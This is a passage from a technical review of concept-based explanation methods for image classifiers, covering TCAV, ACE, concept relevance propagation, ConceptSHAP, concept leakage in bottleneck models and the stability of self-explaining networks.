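TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, the user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. TCAV passes both sets through the image classifier, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary,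 pointing towards the striped pictures.

The next step measures how the score of class $k$ changes when the activations $a(x)$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S_{Ck}(x) = \nabla_a s_k\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{Ck} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } S_{Ck}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

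A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that in 90 percent of zebra pictures, slightly more stripiness would raise the zebra score. The score doesn't measure how much of the decision stripes account for.

The share differs from a contribution. Kim and colleagues point out that it ignores the size of the effect. A concept that raises the score slightly on every image gets 1, while one that raises it greatly on nine images out of ten gets 0.9. The share also ignores how strongly the concept is present. The derivative can be positive for an image with no stripes, even though stripes contributed nothing to its score. The shares of different concepts do not add up to the class score or any other total.

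The choice of layer also matters. If only a linear layer separates the chosen layer from the class scores, the derivative is the same for every image, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. The derivative at that layer is the concept's fixed relevance score, which depends on the arbitrary constant. Changing that constant could therefore turn a TCAV score of 1 into 0 without affecting any probability.

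Any set of pictures produces a direction, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and keep only concepts whose average score differs significantly from 0.5. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, which gives a score of about 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which dots appeared to be important for zebras in one layer.

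One test of TCAV against a known answer used four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written on them. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network had relied on the picture. All four networks used mainly the picture to recognise cabs, while some relied on the caption to recognise cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different concepts a network relies on more, but it doesn't test finer comparisons.

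TCAV also suggested why a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded grade 1 cases as 2. The TCAV score for grade 1 was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

### Finding concepts to score

TCAV users can only test concepts they think of. The method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, called ACE, finds concepts automatically. It takes about 50 images of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It enlarges every piece to the size the classifier expects and records the activations in one of the classifier's later layers. ACE groups pieces with similar activations and drops any piece that fits its group poorly. Each group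 is a concept, and its pieces serve as the example pictures for TCAV.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. A user who had tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed the importance of the jerseys.

They also checked the ranking on 1,000 new images. Using only the five top-ranked concepts, the network reached about 80 percent of its original accuracy. Removing those concepts caused errors on more than 80 percent of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted pieces of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80 percent of these collages, although the parts were not in their usual arrangement.

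These tests show that the top concepts matter, but not that the TCAV scores measure how much each concept contributes, because they remove several concepts at a time and depend only on the order of the scores. ACE could also use any other importance measure instead of TCAV to score the same groups.

### Passing one class score backwards

Concept relevance propagation starts with the score of one class and divides it up among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. It extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation. If neuron $j$ holds an amount $R_j$ of the score, each neuron $i$ that feeds into it receives

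$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these products over all neurons that feed into $j$. Suppose $j$ holds an amount of 6 and its three inputs are 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. They receive 4.5, 3 and −1.5, which add up to 6 again. Nothing is lost from one layer to the next, so the amounts in every layer add up to the original class score.

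This produces a single heat map in which all concepts overlap. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate them by adding conditions. To condition on a class, they start from its score alone and ignore all other outputs. To condition on a concept, they choose the channels that represent it in some hidden layer and discard the amounts held by all other channels in that layer:

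$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. With the conditions "dog" and "fur", the process produces a heat map showing where fur counted for or against the class "dog". Achtibat and colleagues call the sum of the map's values the concept's relevance. This relevance is again a contribution, because the relevances of all channels in the layer add up to the class score.

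The contributions depend on the rule for dividing the score. If the inputs to a neuron almost cancel out, $z_j$ is close to zero, and the formula gives some inputs very large positive amounts and others very large negative amounts. Practitioners therefore use modified rules, often different ones for different layers, and these can give different contributions for the same decision. The totals for a single class also depend on the arbitrary constant, as SENN's contributions do.

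One experiment compared four channels of a VGG16 network that all responded to buttons and keys and had similar activations on the same images. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons contributed positively to the class "remote control", and a channel for typical keyboard layouts contributed negatively. For a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel contributed little to either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Someone looking only at the activations might have thought the four channels were interchangeable. However, each picture was explained for its own class, so showing that the channels separate the two classes would require comparing both class scores on the same picture.

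Achtibat and colleagues also investigated why a network recognised a photograph of a safe. The heat map highlighted a watermark across the middle. The most relevant channels there responded to white strokes, and example images chosen by contribution instead of activation showed that the network used these channels mainly to detect writing. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that the watermark helped the prediction but was not decisive. They then found that one of these channels also contributed strongly to other classes, including whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose training images had similar watermarks. But the same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could make those classes harder to recognise.

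### Turning contributions into sentences

Concept relevance propagation outputs numbers, heat maps and example images, and a person still has to work out what each channel stands for. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives this task to a language model, GPT-4o. The model first names what the example images for each of the five most relevant channels have in common. It then receives the original image, the heat map, the predicted class and the channel's contribution, and describes how the concept appears in the image and relates to the class. Finally, it combines the five descriptions into a short summary without receiving the images again.

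For a lizard that a VGG16 network classified as an American chameleon with 86 percent confidence, the summary attributed 40.62 percent to "lizards", 21.35 percent to elongated shapes with distinct edges and 21.29 percent to green leaves or stems. A rough, scaly texture received 8.60 percent, and circular holes, which the language model matched to the lizard's eye, received 8.14 percent. These figures add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the five channels' combined contribution, not of the whole class score. The calculation leaves out all the other channels in the layer, so a reader could easily be misled into thinking that "lizards" account for two fifths of the decision.

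The language model can also make a doubtful link sound reasonable. One channel responded to matchsticks, pipes and other wooden cylinders, and was the third most relevant for a picture of a cheeseburger. The language model's explanation was that the channel had recognised French fries, which often come with cheeseburgers. This may well be true, but the procedure doesn't test the explanation against the network. The language model was given the predicted class and told to look for a connection, though it was allowed to answer that a concept was unrelated to the image or the class.

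In a questionnaire, 21 volunteers agreed in 92 percent of cases that the explanation of the top concept was useful, compared with 56 to 58 percent for each of the other four concepts. No comparison group saw the heat maps without the texts, and the volunteers could not check whether a sensible explanation was also correct.

### Dividing up accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, object that a list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the classifier uses. They therefore measure how well the concepts work as a set. A small network tries to rebuild one of the classifier's layers from the concept activations alone, and the rest of the classifier continues from there. The completeness of the set $S$ is

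$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts in } S - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the classifier} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

A value of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

Their method ConceptSHAP divides this value among the concepts with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It averages how much completeness increases when concept $i$ joins a set of other concepts:

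$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts. Suppose that concept A alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept B alone has 0.3, and together they reach 0.9. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, for an average of 0.55. B adds 0.3 or 0.4, for an average of 0.35. The two averages add up to 0.9. Yeh and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only way of sharing that always adds up to the total, treats equivalent concepts equally, gives nothing to a concept that never helps, and remains consistent when several completeness scores are combined. To get a score for one class, they calculate completeness only on images of that class.

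This approach can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the other. Predicting the answer better than chance requires knowing both concepts, which together determine it, so each gets a score of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues warn that TCAV could miss such concepts. For example, if the class score is $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_1h_2$, its derivative with respect to the first concept is $1 - 2h_2$. Among the "yes" images, this is 1 when only the first concept is present and −1 when only the second is, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which is treated as no relation in TCAV's significance test.

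However, a ConceptSHAP score is a share of accuracy, not of a class score. A stroke that counts against the 0 may therefore have a high score for that class, because its absence helps to identify images of a 0. Similarly, in a test on film reviews, the negative concept with the larger effect on the prediction had the slightly lower ConceptSHAP score, 0.280 compared with 0.306. Adding phrases typical of that concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases typical of the other negative concept lowered it only to 0.36. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the higher-scoring concept helps more with mildly negative reviews, which the other does not detect.

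Photographs of 50 kinds of animal yielded 53 distinct concepts, many of them relevant to several classes. For example, grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Because 53 concepts can form about nine quadrillion different sets, the average can only be approximated.

### Agreement at the last layer

Fel and colleagues show that many of these differences disappear if the concepts come from the layer just before the class scores. They write the activations of that layer as a sum of concept directions $v_i$ with amounts $h_i$. The rest of the classifier is linear, with a list of weights $w_c$ for class $c$, so

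$$s_c = \sum_i h_i\,(v_i\cdot w_c) + b_c$$

This is the fixed-weight formula again, with $v_i \cdot w_c$ as the relevance score. In this sum, removing a concept lowers the class score by exactly that concept's contribution. Multiplying the derivative of the class score by the concept's activation gives the same number. Integrated gradients does too, by averaging the derivative as the activations rise from zero to their actual values and multiplying that average by the activation. RISE averages the class score over many random removals that leave the concept in place, which gives different numbers but the same ranking.

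If the relevance scores in the invented example are the same for all images, the measures for the 9 are:

| Measure | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative times activation, removal, integrated gradients, relevance propagation | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Share of variance | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

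The last row is the measure used by CRAFT, another post-hoc method. CRAFT weakens all the concepts at random and calculates what share of the variation in the class score is due to each. At the last layer, this share is proportional to the square of the concept's contribution, so it does not show whether the concept counts for or against the class.

Fel and colleagues prove that removal, derivative times activation, integrated gradients and RISE are optimal at this layer on three tests of faithfulness. Two tests remove or add concepts in order of importance and track the class score. The third compares the importance of randomly removed concepts with the effect of removing them. The proof does not cover the plain derivative that TCAV uses. The table shows why, since the derivative ranks concept 3 last even though concept 3 contributes more than concept 4.

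The four methods agree because the layer is linear, which does not show that the explanation is complete. The theorem applies to a class score computed from the concepts, which only approximate the real activations. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the best-balanced extraction method had an average error of 0.57, on a scale where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction. The theorem also covers only one class at a time, so the contributions the methods agree on still depend on the arbitrary constant. In earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear, the methods can disagree, and Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates were generally less faithful there.

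Concept contributions for single images can show the different ways a classifier recognises a class. Fel and colleagues took the images that a network classified as lemons and grouped them by the concept that contributed most. In 90 percent of the images, that concept was the texture of the peel. The network also mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for one because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

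### Removing concepts in combination

Removing concepts one at a time misses cases in which one concept can replace another, as in the masking test with the animal's ear. The abductive and contrastive explanations of Canizales and colleagues avoid this by testing sets of concepts. For trained classifiers, the method uses the vision-language model CLIP. Sentences about a harbour, for example, give a direction in CLIP's space for the concept "harbour". The method uses a linear map to translate the classifier's activations into that space, erases concepts there, translates the result back and passes it to the last part of the classifier.

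This can produce hundreds or thousands of explanations for one image, so Canizales and colleagues count how many images of a class share each explanation. This gives a share of images, as a TCAV score does, but an image counts only if the explanation's concepts are enough to keep or change its label. For example, "harbour" alone was enough for some pictures of ships. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than larger sets.

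The results depend heavily on how the method erases a concept. For correctly classified cars, one search procedure found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with one way of erasing, 167 with another and 56 with a third. Some of the most widely shared explanations also made little sense. When CLIP itself classified satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were among the top five explanations for fields of annual crops. The classifier may respond to something irrelevant in these images, or the direction labelled "coal" may represent something else, such as dark soil.

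## Do the scores match what the classifier uses, and do they stay stable?

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes each class score from the same activations and relevance scores that it displays, so the last step of its explanation is faithful by construction. But the explanation also depends on what the activations represent. A high relevance score for a diagonal stroke is still misleading if the stroke's activation also encodes which digit the image shows.

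### Setting a score to zero

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing one concept at a time. They set its relevance to zero, measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, and correlated these drops with the original scores. They tested SENN's learned concepts on MNIST. On several small tabular datasets, where SENN used the columns as concepts, they also tested LIME and SHAP, two post-hoc methods that estimate each input's importance from the classifier's outputs for altered inputs. They charted the correlations and concluded that SENN did better.

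Removing a feature from an ordinary image network is awkward because the experimenter has to replace the pixels with something else, such as black or an average grey. In SENN, setting a concept's score to zero removes exactly one term from the sum, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider the removal test more reliable for their model.

The test proves little, because the class score changes by that term whatever the term means. Even the degenerate classifier described earlier would pass. One of its concepts is always 1, and that concept's relevance is the class score from an opaque network. Removing that concept sets every digit's probability to one tenth, and removing any other concept changes nothing. As long as the winning class score is positive, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the explanation is worthless.

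A low correlation would not prove much either, because the change in probability also depends on the activations and the softmax function. In the invented example of the 9, removing concept 1 lowers the probability by 0.46 and removing concept 3 lowers it by 0.12, while removing concept 2 or 4 raises it slightly. The relevance scores of concepts 1 to 4 for the 9 are 3, 2, −1 and 0.5, and their correlation with the falls in probability is only 0.50. Adding −3 to concept 2's relevance for every class increases the correlation to 0.85 without changing any probability. For the same classifier, the correlation is 0.86 if contributions replace the relevance scores and 0.99 if Wang and Wang's weighted contrasts do.

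The test also leaves the image unchanged. Erasing the stroke from the image would give the parametrizer a different input, which might change all of its scores. MACE's masking test comes closer to measuring this effect because it erased parts of the image. FLINT's agreement rate doesn't apply here because SENN has no separate interpreter whose predictions could differ from its own.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) state in *GlanceNets* that the final sum in a model with fixed weights guarantees that, once the activations and weights are known, the image holds no further information about the class score. They add that such a model is still only as interpretable as its concepts.

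### Telling odd from even with a 4 and a 5

Concept leakage occurs when an activation carries information beyond the concept it is supposed to measure. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it on MNIST, using equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s. For each image, one network computed two concept activations, the probability that the digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network had to decide from these two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. Because no digit was a 4 or a 5, the second network would have been right about half the time without leakage, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

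The odd-even task could not have influenced the concepts, because Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the first network before they trained the second. The activations carried the information because they were probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 both mean "not a 4", but the first image looks more like a 4. The activation for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone distinguishes odd from even digits with 86 percent accuracy.

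Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different division of the digits. They trained the concepts only on 4s and 5s and tested them on the other eight digits. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50 percent, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100 percent. A concept bottleneck model had a leakage of about 28 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64 percent. (On this scale, the 69 percent accuracy in the original experiment is a leakage of 38 percent.)

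Their own design, GlanceNet, reduced leakage to about 2 percent by refusing to classify unfamiliar images. It rejects an image if the activations are far from those of every training class or if its decoder cannot rebuild the image well. It rejected about 85 percent of the test images, which the researchers then labeled at random. Without the rejection step, leakage was about 30 percent, so the concepts were no purer than those of the ordinary model. Randomly labeling 85 percent of the images would alone reduce leakage from 30 percent to about 5 percent. Rejecting unfamiliar images also does not reduce leakage on images that resemble the training data.

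In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts with no meaning at all. They took 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s and drew random boundaries through the space of possible images. Each concept recorded which side of one boundary an image fell on. They then trained networks to tell odd from even using only these concepts, either as yes-or-no answers or as predicted probabilities:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no answers (%) | Accuracy with probabilities (%) |
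|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network working directly on the pixels reached 99 percent accuracy. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a classifier's concepts are meaningful. Limiting each concept to a yes-or-no answer reduces the problem but does not remove it, because enough meaningless answers together still describe the image fairly well.

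### How leakage distorts relevance

Leakage can also change which concepts appear important. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three independent, equally important concepts, where the correct class was "yes" if at least two were present. They then trained a concept bottleneck model with labels for only two of the concepts. Those two concepts determine the class only when they agree, which is half the time, so guessing the rest would give 75 percent accuracy. The model exceeded 90 percent because the activations for both concepts also carried information about the third.

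In such a model, the weight of the first concept partly reflects the third. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the final step overstated the first concept's importance in the rule that generated the data. They tried adding a third, unlabelled activation, but this did not help because the activation did not reliably represent the missing concept. In a separate test on MNIST, they used a method that removes correlations between the activations, but each concept could still be predicted from the activations meant for the others, and the importance assigned to the concepts was still wrong.

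Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found similar effects in knee X-rays and bird photographs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained models to grade arthritis from a single concept and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade jointly had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single activation must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept does not contain. Models that learned the concept first performed much more like the predictor with true values.

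For the bird images, Margeloiu and colleagues also compared how much each concept mattered to the models with how much it mattered to a predictor using the true concepts. The model that learned its concepts first scored 0.47 and the joint model scored 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. Joint training had the lowest error rate of the three training methods in the original work on concept bottleneck models, so it may have gained part of that accuracy by making the explanation worse.

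SENN's joint training and its reconstruction penalty both make leakage more likely. Researchers cannot measure this leakage in the same way, because SENN's concepts have no true labels to compare the activations with. Marconato and colleagues argue that without any concept labels, no training method can guarantee that the learned concepts match those a person would use.

### Measuring leakage

If a model has labelled concepts, information theory offers a direct measure. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what an activation reveals about the class with what the true concept reveals:

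$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(h_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the class, $c_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, and $h_i$ is its activation. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anything else is known, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If knowing the true label for "diagonal stroke" removes 10 percent of the uncertainty about a digit's class, and knowing the activation removes 25 percent, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is 0.15. A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information two concepts' activations share than their true labels do.

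Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every class right. They then replaced all the activations with the true concept values. One model matched the accuracy of a final layer trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. The second model's final layer had come to depend on finer differences between activations, such as 0.7 versus 0.9, which disappeared when both became 1. The leakage scores correctly ranked this model as leakier.

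The correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. Giving more weight to the concept labels during training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage also came from incomplete lists of concepts, activations that can hold more information than the labels, and a final layer too simple for the true relation between concepts and classes.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information-theoretic measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the type of model used to estimate the information.

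A low leakage score does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives both scores for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept as a list of numbers (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Class predicted from the image (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

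The last design's concept activations have almost no leakage because the design doesn't use them to predict the class.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards an activation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. They add a penalty for information unrelated to the concept and report that this makes the activations more interpretable.

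### In defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes that leakage is always harmful. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. The paper considers leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the list while each named concept keeps its own identifiable place in the model, where a user can still correct it.

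His main example is a model that classifies birds using 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. An extra training term penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values, which encourages the model to use those concepts properly. This model reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for a model limited to the 22 concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two training runs of the limited model shared 4.5, so the leaky model matched the limited model almost as closely as a repeat run would. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

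This is good evidence that leakage need not change which named concepts have the largest weights. However, the overlap does not show how much of each class score comes from those concepts. Weights depend on the scale of the activations, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from the unlabelled activations, and a list of the five largest weights would not explain that part of the gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same incomplete list explains no more and is less accurate. That seems right as long as the reader knows the explanation is partial.

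### How much the scores change between similar images

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the nearby image with the largest change in relevance scores relative to the change in activations:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio, near a given image, of the change in relevance scores to the change in concept activations. If the scores change by 0.6 and the activations by 0.2, the ratio is 3. A low estimate means the scores are stable around that image. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods don't use concepts, so for these the denominator is the change in the input.

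Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint random noise to an image of a digit. The classifier's probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the heat maps from the post-hoc methods changed considerably. Measured by the ratio, SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods on various datasets.

Following gradients made the search for SENN's worst case efficient. The other methods required trying images one at a time, with at most 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the rest. A limited search can miss the worst case, so the true ratios for these other methods may be even higher than reported.

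The units are a bigger problem for the comparison. On tabular data, SENN's concepts are the input columns, and the denominator is the same for every method. With learned concepts, SENN's ratio depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations, as P3 does, so comparing it with a pixel-based ratio makes little sense.

Comparing SENN with itself at different penalty strengths provides evidence that the robustness loss stabilises the scores. Without the penalty, slightly different versions of the same digit received very different and sometimes contradictory explanations. A strength of only 0.0002 made the explanations more consistent. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also compared two people in the COMPAS data on reoffending whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The penalty made the two explanations more consistent.

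On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy as the penalty increased. Unexpectedly, however, the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting. The pattern on MNIST was similar.

### A 9 with the activations of a 2

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that SENN's explanations can change drastically while its relevance scores stay almost the same. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and made small changes to an image of a 9. The altered image still looked like the original, the network still classified it as a 9, and the relevance scores hardly changed. But the concept activations now resembled those of a 2, so a reader would have seen the concepts of a 2 in the explanation.

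The effect occurred in more than one image. Zheng and colleagues measured how close the activations of altered test images could come to those of an image of a different digit. These distances were typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit. For example, an altered 9 could be closer in its activations to some 2 than an ordinary 9 is to the most similar other 9.

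SENN's stability measure misses this because it only looks at the relevance scores, while the explanation consists of scores and activations. The change in one concept's contribution has two parts:

$$\theta'h' - \theta h = \theta'\,(h' - h) + (\theta' - \theta)\,h$$

where the primes mark the values for the altered image. Stable relevance scores keep the second part small. Nothing limits the first part, which comes from the activation. For example, if a relevance score stays at 2 while the activation falls from 1 to 0, the contribution falls from 2 to 0.

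The measure divides the change in the relevance scores by the change in the activations, and a lower ratio counts as more stable. Larger changes in the activations therefore make the scores look more stable. If both change by 0.1, the ratio is 1. If the relevance scores still change by 0.1 but the activations change by 5, the ratio falls to 0.02.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the relevance scores to change with the activations, as they would for a real 2, and did not explain why they didn't. One possible reason is the failure described earlier, in which the parametrizer classifies the digit by itself and produces scores that lead to the right answer almost regardless of the activations. If the activations can change from those of a 9 to something like those of a 2 without changing the answer, they may have had little influence on it. The result would then be evidence against SENN's faithfulness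 as well as its stability. Testing this explanation would require giving the network the activations of many different digits while keeping the relevance scores for the 9.

### Perfectly stable weights, unstable prototypes

The prototype network of Li and colleagues has constant weights, so its relevance scores never change. Its local Lipschitz value is therefore zero for every image, which makes it perfectly stable by SENN's measure. Zheng and colleagues trained a version with 15 prototypes and again changed the images slightly without changing the predictions.

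One image of a 2 was originally at a distance of 0.23 from its nearest prototype, which also looked like a 2. After the change, the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the two prototypes that looked like a 2 were at 1.29 and 1.12. The network still classified the image as a 2. Someone who took the nearest prototype as the reason would conclude that the network classified the image as a 2 because it looked like a 0.

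For nearly all unaltered test images, the prototypes of the correct digit were closer on average than those of any other digit. For the altered images, the distances to the correct digit and to the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution. The network still classified them correctly because it uses a weighted sum of all 15 distances, not just the smallest. The full list of contributions would still have added up to the right answer, but a reader would have had little reason to expect that answer from the list.

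### Making the activations stable

Zheng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered images designed to disturb its concepts, so that it learns to give them the right activations. The second is a limit on how fast the activations can change with the image:

$$\|h(x) - h(x_0)\| \le K\,\|x - x_0\|$$

for images $x$ close to $x_0$ and some constant $K$. Together with SENN's condition P3, this means that the relevance scores can change by at most $LK$ times the change in the pixels. Neither part of the explanation could then change abruptly between nearly identical images, provided that $K$ and $L$ are small.

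Some applications meet the second condition automatically. In their work on mobile networks, Nowosadko and colleagues describe stability in terms of relevance scores and concepts, as the original paper did, but their concepts are the inputs themselves, so $h(x) = x$ and $K$ is 1. The gap that Zheng and colleagues found arises only when a network has to compute the concepts.

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, took up the first remedy for concept bottleneck models. In bird photographs, knee X-rays and a version of MNIST with labelled concepts, small changes to the images could remove a concept from the explanation, add one, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In a knee X-ray, for example, the activation for bone spurs could become very high while the predicted arthritis grade stayed the same, and a doctor who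 trusted that activation might treat a problem that does not exist.

Concepts learned jointly with the class were easier to disturb than concepts learned before it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts more likely to depend on accidental associations with the class, which is also a common explanation for leakage. They combine adversarial training with a schedule in which the network learns only the concepts for the first half of training, then concepts and classes together. They report that this made the concepts more robust on all three datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out that a small change can disturb either the concepts or the class in such models, so protecting one is not enough.

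Studies disagree on whether concepts make the predicted class more stable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute this to different definitions of robustness. They compared an ordinary network with a concept-based one built on the same layers, using an image generator that can vary a picture gradually or switch individual concepts on and off. On bird images, the concept-based model's predictions changed more often than the ordinary network's at every strength of variation, but the difference was statistically significant only when the generator switched five concepts at once. On a set of ten everyday classes, both models' predictions almost never changed.

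The number of concepts that switched in the generated picture was a poor predictor of whether the concept-based model would change its answer. Many of these concepts had little relevance to the class, and the model was fairly insensitive to them. The size of the change in the model's activations was a better predictor.

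## Why is it hard to tell what a learned concept means?

Even faithful and stable scores explain a decision only to a reader who knows what the concepts mean. The concepts of a self-explaining neural network (SENN) have no names, so the reader has to infer their meaning from pictures. In the digit figure of their 2018 paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show each concept as a small grid of the training images that activate it most strongly. Concept 3 strongly supports the predictions for both test digits. Its grid contains mostly 7s, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola associate it with diagonal strokes, which both test digits share. Concept 4, whose grid contains mostly stylised 2s, also matters for the second digit but counts against the prediction for the first.

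*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the student review by Elbaghdadi and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, describes concept 3 differently, as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke. It says the concept supports the prediction of a 9 because the 9 seems to contain both. The review adds that such explanations "require some imagination".

A grid of 7s can't show which description is right, because every 7 has a bar, a diagonal, and a corner where they meet. The concept could respond to any of these, or simply to 7s. Testing it on other images could help distinguish the descriptions, but the figure includes no such test. For example, a slanted 1 should activate concept 3 strongly if the concept is a diagonal stroke, but not if the bar is also required.

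Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the concepts learned from CIFAR-10's colour photographs by their dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes and vertical lines. The network classified one deer as a ship, and they took the explanation as a sign that a blue background had caused the error. A shared colour is easier to spot in a grid than a shared stroke, but "blue" could still mean sky, water or any plain background.

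### Two student reproductions

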